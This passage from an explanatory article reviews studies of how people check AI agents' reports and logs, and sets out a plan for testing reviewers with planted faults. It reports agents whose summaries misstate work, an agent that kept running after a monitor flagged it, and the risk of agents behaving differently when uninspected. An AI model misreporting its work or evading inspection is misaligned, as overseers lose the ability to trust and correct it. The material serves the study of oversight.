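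The bigger problem is that each format had its own questions. The score for wrong answers depends on only two questions per format, and the two in the requirements set may have been easier. Scoring also differed, because "too little information" counted as a correct verdict on both wrong answers in the cited-summary set but on only one of the two in each other set. With 23 verdicts per format, changing one verdict moves the score by more than four percentage points. The ranking of the formats is therefore unsettled and worth retesting with the same questions for every format.

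Participants also ranked the formats, along with the full Magentic-UI log. On average, they liked requirements and assumptions best (2.08, where 1 is the top rank), followed by the cited summary (2.17), the flowchart (2.75) and the full log (3.00). Eight of them also ranked the formats by how well each would help them check an answer. The full log came first (2.00) and the flowchart last (3.25). These participants seem to have thought detail helps with checking, but didn't enjoy reading it.

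### Linking the checklist to the log

For the last study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the log itself. Each one linked to the passage and screenshot that supported it. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met a requirement, left it unresolved or contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain log. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Half of the answers were wrong.

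| Measure | Plain log | With linked checklist | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

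Hedges' *g* is an effect size like those in the in-car study, with a correction for small samples. For two separate groups of verdicts, the formula is

*g* = *J* × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) ÷ *s*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the typical spread of the values around them, and *J* is the correction, a number just below 1. People who found an error took 41 seconds less with the checklist. The spread was about 62 seconds and the correction 0.97, so *g* is 0.97 × (−41 ÷ 62), or about −0.65. The minus sign means less time. This is a medium effect, while 0.18 is negligible and 0.85 is large.

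A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the checklist may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every verdict as independent even though each person gave several.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the plain log and the same number with the checklist. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the checklist only because participants accepted two right answers that people had rejected with the plain log.

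The checklist also made readers' confidence less useful as a warning. With the plain log, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.05 if it was right and 3.64 if it was wrong, so low confidence was some sign of a mistake. With the checklist, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so asking people how sure they were would not have helped identify the wrong answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. They prepared the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's log, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, readers saw a tick, which was more convincing than the log entry. For the order move, a tick beside "All 120,000 order numbers appear exactly once" should come from a query that software ran, and anything based only on the agent's own report should have a different mark.

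Accuracy might differ outside the laboratory. Many participants redid the task themselves using the web, which probably narrowed the gap between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Why a sensible process persuades people

When participants in the flowchart study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible series of steps can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent carries out one of them badly.

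In one question, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. Most people would search for hikes, check their ratings and read the reviews. An agent that does the same still gets the answer wrong if it never checks whether the reviewers had children, and a box labelled "read reviews" doesn't show whether it checked this. An agent can produce a sensible plan and then get a detail wrong in any step. It's natural to judge the result by the method anyway, because a sensible method is often a sign of careful work in human colleagues.

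The presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". People also checked the easiest things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

Leaving out the agent's process caused a different problem. One participant said the "context is very torn apart" in the list of requirements and assumptions. Another couldn't combine the list's separate points into a decision, and had trouble with the cited summary too. An early error makes everything after it unreliable, but the summary sometimes reversed the order of the steps, which hid this. Some people found errors because they knew the process and noticed that the agent had skipped something.

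A list of steps therefore helps readers catch errors in the agent's choice of steps, but they can see errors within a step only if each line includes the result, as in "Tried 3 ways to extract the addresses, none reliable". Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and which alternatives it had passed over.

### Reasoning text and preferences

Larger experiments have tested how people respond to a model's written reasoning. They used short questions rather than agent runs, but readers still had to decide whether to accept an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry exam questions that most of the participants couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether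 an answer was right. Each person saw one of five formats.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, although their results are slightly more favorable to full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The danger is clearer when people found the reasoning helpful. They then accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful. The researchers think the reasoning persuades people because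 it resembles how a human expert works through a problem.

Showing readers arguments for and against an answer reduced their acceptance of wrong answers the most. With only 25 people per format, a gap of seven percentage points could be due to chance, but the idea is easy to try. A milestone report could include one line with the best reason to doubt the result. For the order move, that line might be "The trial used only recent orders, so it may have missed problems in older ones."

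More text doesn't necessarily help people reason, either. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten puzzles like those in law school admission tests. Some saw only the model's answer, some its full reasoning before the answer, and others a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People with summaries did as well as those with the answer alone. In a poster on this study, *Explaining Too Much* (2026), Fernandes adds that the format affected both how well people did and how much they overestimated themselves, but that reasoning text can change performance without making people better at monitoring it. That self-monitoring matters for people supervising an agent because they use it to judge when to look further.

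People's preferences are a poor guide to which format will help them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants and planted a single error in some of the reasoning. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led them to report more errors that weren't there.

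This seems to contradict the poor results with Magentic-UI's step list, but the reasoning in Lim and colleagues' study averaged about four steps, which anyone can read in order. With 400 steps, readers need some structure to find their way, even though it may make the work look tidier than it was.

When reasoning appears may matter less. In the online study *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning to 68 people immediately, after a delay or only on request, and found that timing had no significant effect. Wording did affect trust, which rose with phrases that expressed certainty and fell with those that expressed doubt. An agent that writes confidently about everything could therefore make its weak claims as persuasive as its strong ones.

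### When the checks pass and the work is wrong

Agents often present finished work with a list of passed checks, even when the work contains a silent defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people handle this by asking 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two and failed visibly in the other two.

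Participants could submit their work only after it passed a set of automatic checks, which did not catch the silent defects. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

Participants easily identified the visible failures, where a check failed and a comment named the problem, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for a billing program, so the overall figure reflects the choice of defects as much as people's vigilance.

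The billing program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To catch the mistake, somebody has to think of that test or spot the error in the code.

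The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. Almost everyone did some checking, but in 23 tasks the checks stayed generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Most of the attempts failed at this stage. In five other tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

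Someone who reads a report saying "all checks passed" is in much the same position. The report would help more if it named an important case that the checks didn't cover, such as "The checks passed, but none of them includes a refund," because the reader wouldn't have to guess which test is missing. The study didn't try such a message, so how much it would help is unknown.

People's confidence was no better a warning of a missed defect here than with the linked checklist. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although fixing a defect also takes time.

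People's ratings of their own thoroughness also helped show whether they had caught a defect, but only when compared with their usual ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. It may be better to ask reviewers "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than "Are you sure it's right?"

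When participants fixed a defect, they were not typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A product that treats clicks or comments as evidence of careful review could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

**Practice and recent failures.** Participants completed three tasks, learned how they had done, and then completed three more. They found 10 of 36 silent defects before the feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They did extra checking about as often as before but recognised defects more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed, so they were no better at judging when they had missed a defect.

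A visible failure may also make people briefly more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct work came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a long series of successful milestones would leave readers less prepared to catch a defective one.

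Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed.

### How people read agents' work on the job

Researchers ask people in experiments to look for mistakes, but people at work have other things to do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They put their effort into instructions and planning beforehand, and into review afterwards.

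They usually gave agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary. When they did suspect trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. When an agent strayed, one of them stopped it, changed the request and started again, having found that a new instruction rarely got it back on track.

The developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. The last column compares each with evidence from other studies or the order move:

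| Shortcut | What a developer did | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the plan | Read the plan and ignored what the agent did "in between" | Agents in recorded coding sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps |
| Trust the tests | Reviewed test results because that was easier than reading code | Silent defects pass the tests |
| Skim | Glanced over names and summaries for anything odd | "I handled some formatting differences" doesn't look odd |
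| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | Released a feature in a programming language learned within the last month | The beginners in the silent-defect study fixed the fewest defects |

Dhanorkar and colleagues don't consider these shortcuts lazy. A person who reads everything an agent produces loses much of the benefit of using one, and the developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. But when these shortcuts fail, developers see no sign of it. One developer had a better method, which was to run the same request through two agents and feel reassured if they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

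Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers. They described what they remembered doing, and the agents of mid-2025 handled shorter tasks than current ones. People who supervise overnight runs may have developed different habits.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched people work instead of asking them about it, but had only four participants. Each engineer used an agent called Cline to write a program that copied data between Excel files. All four paid close attention at the start, when they worked out the request, and three read the plan carefully. As Cline produced page after page of text, two looked around the room, and a third made the remark quoted in the study's title.

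At the end, the participants checked that the Excel file looked right and left the code alone. One said, "It worked," and another, "I trust Cline." Afterwards, none could say how many functions the program had, and only two could explain what the first one did. The function count is a weak test of oversight, because someone can judge a program well without knowing it. It matters more that nobody changed the program, even though only two felt confident that it could handle unusual cases. The one participant who looked further had noticed a mistake in the output.

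Checking only the output is a sensible way to save effort when the output reveals the mistake. For the order move, a reader would open a few recent orders, which all have addresses.

Supervising an agent isn't necessarily restful, either. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) used EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity to estimate developers' mental load, and found that it was higher with an agent than with an AI tool that didn't act on its own. Managers may be wrong to assume that delegation leaves people with plenty of energy for careful review.

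### The formats side by side

The table lists the formats that researchers have tested. A dash means there is no comparable figure. Where a cell has two numbers separated by "against", the second is for the ordinary interface in the same study. The rows can't be ranked because the tasks, participants and definitions of accuracy differ. For instance, AgentGUI and VibeTrace users only answered questions about a log.

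HANSEL, which reopens an agent's sources for the reader, raised readers' confidence more than their accuracy, as did the linked checklist. Spoken updates also raised trust in the in-car study. Only the flowchart, the cited summary, the requirements list and the plain log have both accuracy and preference figures from people judging an agent's answers, and those figures all come from short web searches.

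| Format | Time | Accuracy | Confidence or trust | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log with summaries (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 233 seconds | Found 13 of 24 wrong answers | 4.17 of 7 | Last of four |
| Flowchart (same researchers) | 391 seconds | 9 of 23 correct verdicts on wrong answers | — | Third of four |
| Cited summary (same researchers) | 390 seconds | 12 of 23 | — | Second of four |
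| Requirements and assumptions (same researchers) | 525 seconds | 15 of 23 | — | First of four |
| Linked checklist (same researchers) | 221 seconds | Found 13 of 24 wrong answers | 4.60 of 7 | — |
| Full reasoning (Palod and colleagues) | — | Rejected 46% of wrong answers, the same as with no explanation | — | Helpful in 57% of responses |
| Arguments for and against (same researchers) | — | Rejected 53% of wrong answers, against 46% with no explanation | — | Helpful in 72% of responses |
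| Code with passing checks (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 5.8 minutes if missed, 10.8 if fixed | Fixed 28 of 71 silent defects | 4.13 of 5 | — |
| HANSEL | 130 against 168 seconds | Corrected 19 against 17 of 28 wrong answers | 6.05 against 4.82 of 7 | Less effort |
| AgentGUI | 90 against 145 seconds a question | 93% against 80% of questions | — | Less effort and frustration |
| VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | 44 against 100 seconds a question | 95% against 76% of questions | — | — |
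| Atlas | — | — | — | All 14 preferred it for understanding decisions |
| Spoken updates in a car | Same by design | — | Trust about 0.3 points higher on a 7-point scale | Better user experience |

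## Testing a reporting scheme and adjusting it over time

The published studies used other people's tasks and readers, so an organisation has to test its own reports to know whether they work. Official guidance gives little help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that guidance for clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap at AI companies in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Outside testers have planted faults in agents' work to see what automatic monitors miss, but nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

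One proposal is to plant faults and count the share that nobody catches. Other fields already do this. US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratories don't.

### Running the test

Suppose the company behind the online shop now receives 200 agent reports a month, and eight employees read them. It wants to know whether to replace short reports, like the one that began "The migration is complete", with seven-part ones.

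1. Collect ten past runs with known faults, using customer complaints, reversed changes and incident records. If there are too few, plant harmless faults in copies of old runs that nobody relies on.
2. Add ten runs that somebody has compared with the full log and found sound.
3. Write a report on each run in both formats. Every reader sees half the runs in one format and half in the other, and the formats swap for half of the readers, so both cover the same runs.
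4. Ask readers what they would do next and why. Someone who rejects a faulty report for an unrelated reason hasn't found the fault.
5. Record the time and each reader's confidence, then reveal the faults.

The results, invented here, might look like this:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Short report | Seven-part report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Faults found ÷ faulty reports read | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
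| False alarms | Sound reports rejected ÷ sound reports read | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Review time | Average minutes from opening a report to deciding | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence when wrong | Average rating, from 1 to 5, when accepting a faulty report | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Interruptions | Messages per hour that sought the reader's attention | 5 | 3 |

The company has to count interruptions during a week or two of ordinary work with each format, because a test with old reports doesn't interrupt anybody. During that time, it can also measure how long people take to act on a report. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

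Detection improved by 25 percentage points, but with 40 verdicts per format, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 points. The range is wider if some readers are consistently more careful than others. A test of this size can reveal only large improvements.

Half of the reports in the test are faulty, far more than in ordinary work. If 5% of the 200 monthly reports are faulty, the longer format would catch 2.5 more faults a month, but it would also add 400 minutes of reading and about ten false alarms. Ignoring the false alarms, the change is worthwhile if a missed fault takes more than 400 ÷ 2.5 = 160 minutes to fix. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this figure the break-even defect cost. With it, the company can decide without first agreeing on exactly how long a missed fault takes to fix.

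### Which faults to plant

Some of the faults should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI models that check clinical notes. Both papers tested AI, but an omission also leaves a person who sees only the report with nothing on the page to question.

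The faults should also vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some that were deliberately wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. A test with only glaring faults will therefore make any format look good.

Experts who noticed an error also didn't necessarily act on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% where it was right. Asking people only "Do you see a problem?" would not show whether they act on the problems they see.

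Readers don't need to look for faults that ordinary code can find. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program with fixed rules found all 553 faults planted in recorded evidence, while two AI judges found 342 and 319. The company should use code to compare the monthly totals and leave questions such as whether the trial orders were typical to its readers.

Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted faults to overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. For the checkers of clinical notes, detection and false alarms both rose steeply on real notes. Results for real past faults therefore belong in a separate column.

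### Why ratings can't replace detection rates

Asking the eight readers which format they trust would be much easier but less reliable, because they can't account for faults they never noticed. The linked checklist described earlier made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them find more errors.

People can misjudge even their own speed. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster.

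Ratings show whether people will put up with a format, which matters because people soon stop reading reports they hate. The company could use ratings to choose between two formats with similar detection rates.

### How many logs to check

A test with known faults measures the readers. To find out how often the reports themselves are wrong, somebody has to compare full logs with their reports. If a share *q* of reports contains a serious misstatement, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one is

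*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Random checks | If 5% of reports are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Twenty checks that find no misstatement are weak reassurance, because at 95% confidence the error rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out an error rate of *q* at that confidence takes about 3 ÷ *q* checks, none of which finds a misstatement. For a 5% error rate, that means 59 checks, which take about 30 hours at half an hour each.

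The formula assumes that the checker recognises every misstatement. If the checker spots only four out of five, 20 checks have a 56% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% takes 74 checks. Going through the report claim by claim would miss omissions, so the checker can read the log first, write down what the report ought to mention, and only then open the report.

Random checks can easily miss the runs that matter most. Suppose ten of the 200 monthly runs delete records or email customers. If the company checks 20 runs at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. The company should check all ten, along with a random sample of the rest.

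Checking only high-stakes runs wouldn't be enough either, because nobody would learn about faults in work that seemed safe. An agent might also come to behave differently where it expects no inspection, a danger raised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The company should tally checks of high-stakes runs separately from other checks, because high-stakes runs may go wrong more or less often than others, which would make a combined error rate misleading.

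### How long use can change readers

The same reports may work less well after a year because the people reading them have changed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people who supervise agents lose practice, as Bainbridge said operators do, and stop paying close attention to what they approve because most requests are routine. They think current products make this worse by presenting long, fast-moving records in a form that suits the agent's processing rather than the person's attention.

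The researchers also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. A tired reader approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers then train agents on such approvals, later agents will produce more such summaries, and readers will examine them even less.

Their evidence includes studies of skill loss, recordings of brain activity from people who wrote essays with AI, and complaints from users who struggle to stay attentive. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures from one of the studies, at four Polish endoscopy centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI into routine practice and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the drop. A randomised experiment cited in *Using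 Biometrics* offers stronger evidence about learning. People who had AI help with unfamiliar programming scored 17% lower on a later skills test, and those who delegated everything lost the most.

There is also some evidence that people adapt. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 95 engineers answered two surveys six months apart and reported that their work had shifted modestly towards verification, though this doesn't show that they found more faults.

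Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn to judge agents as they learned to judge search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show whether people get better at supervising them. None of these studies tracked people reading agents' reports for months to count what they missed, so the argument is plausible but unproven for this kind of work.

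The company can find out by repeating its test every six months with new runs. Waiting for an accident would be worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a formality long before any failure reveals it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, and these fit milestone reports best:

- **Own judgement first.** Before opening the 7 a.m. report, the manager writes down what must be true for the shop to reopen, such as "every order has an address".
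- **Review in batches.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the related changes together, so the reader can judge them as a whole instead of approving them one by one.
- **Practice and rest.** Readers regularly do some of the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Separate roles.** The person who approves the work is not the person who benefits from its approval.

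They also recommend planting known errors and checking agents' summaries against the raw logs. The evidence for having readers judge first is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which techniques that make people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, though users may like such systems less. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which a related technique did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. The company could try judging first with half its readers before requiring it of everyone.

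### When faults become rare

Participants in the in-car study wanted less detail once an assistant had proved reliable, and fewer messages demand less of their attention. But a history of reliability can also make people less likely to notice the assistant's next fault.

Psychologists have studied this by asking people to find targets in images. In an experiment cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently decline. If the same is true of reports, a complacent reader could still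 spot a fault when given a reason to expect one.

Lijo observed something similar in an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. In one condition, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when it was told this rate, but when it was told the rate was only 3%, it skipped most of its checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling it to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. The experiment used a single model and no people, but it shows that a reviewer can miss errors when it relies on an outdated record.

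Planting faults in everyday work may keep readers alert as well as measure their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added extra targets to a search for rare letters and told people afterwards where each one had been. In one experiment, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68% to 76%. In another, all the extra targets were the same letter, and people got better at finding that letter but not the other target letter. A company that plants only wrong totals may therefore make its readers better at finding wrong totals but not other faults.

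Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image made people even more likely to answer "nothing there", probably because it kept confirming that most images had no target. For reports, it seems best to give reviewers immediate feedback on each planted fault but not to confirm each sound report. This is an extrapolation from searches that last a few seconds.

Airports test screeners by projecting fake weapons onto bag scans. When a screener spots one, the system reveals that it was fake, and the screener inspects the same bag again without it. To plant faults safely, the company could likewise reveal each one as soon as the reader decides, before anyone acts on the report, and then give the reader the true report to review.

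The results shouldn't be used to judge individual readers. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats and found that about 100 per screener gave a first indication of performance, while decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, required about 214 on average. If the company plants faults in 3% of its 200 monthly reports, each of the eight readers will see fewer than one a month on average and need more than ten years to reach 100.

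Screeners detected a larger share of projected threat images than of real items in covert tests, so even a reliable score can overstate their performance. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the detection rate approaches 90%.

### When to show less, and when to show more again

The company can send fewer messages without doing fewer checks. How far it cuts should depend on the type of task, the stakes and recent spot checks:

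| Type of task | At first | After a good record | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, such as editing product descriptions | A report for each milestone | After 59 clean random checks, a weekly summary, with misses reported separately | Random checks and the full log |
| Costly to correct, such as moving orders | A seven-part report for each milestone | Successes together in one message, misses as they happen | Evidence for every milestone |
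| Impossible to reverse, such as deleting records | A checkpoint with evidence | No reduction | The checkpoint |

The company has to count clean checks separately for each type of task, because an agent that describes product edits accurately may still misreport a database move. For a task that runs twice a year, reaching 59 checks would take almost 30 years, so its reports should stay detailed.

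Shorter reports alone don't justify ending review of a type of work. Lijo offers a model for calculating when skipping review makes sense. If finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Showing that an agent is that reliable takes 352 clean checks in a row.

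Full detail should return in these cases:

- A random check finds a serious misstatement. The count for that type of task starts again from zero.
- The model, its tools or its instructions change. Earlier checks describe an agent that the company no longer uses.
- An incident occurs. The company restores detail for every task that could share the cause, and compares earlier reports on those tasks with their logs.
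- Readers' detection rate falls in the six-monthly test.

A model update may well improve the reports, in which case the extra detail is only temporary. Requiring the full 59 clean checks after every small update would be impractical, so the company could ask for 20 after a minor update and all 59 after a change of model.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
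| Reviews get faster while nearly every report still wins approval | Readers expect every report to be sound | Plant varied faults and rotate readers |
| Complex runs get no more review time than simple ones | Readers skim | Put unusual choices first and split long reports |
| Readers catch almost every planted fault, but customers find others | The planted faults are too easy or too similar | Use recent real faults, including omissions |
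| Readers are as confident about faulty reports as about sound ones | Fluent wording or ticks persuade them | Mark which results come from software, and include the best reason to doubt the result |
| Readers notice faults but approve the work anyway | Approval is easier than objecting, or targets reward volume | Offer a clear alternative and drop the targets |
| Readers reject many sound reports | Reports give minor uncertainties the same weight as serious ones | Keep warnings for facts that could change the decision |
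| Readers open the full log for routine runs | The report lacks a fact they need | Ask what they look for and add it |
| Problems wait hours for action after somebody spots them | Nobody on duty can stop the run | Name a person with the authority to stop it |
| Misstatements increase after an update | The new version reports its work differently | Restore full detail and start counting again |
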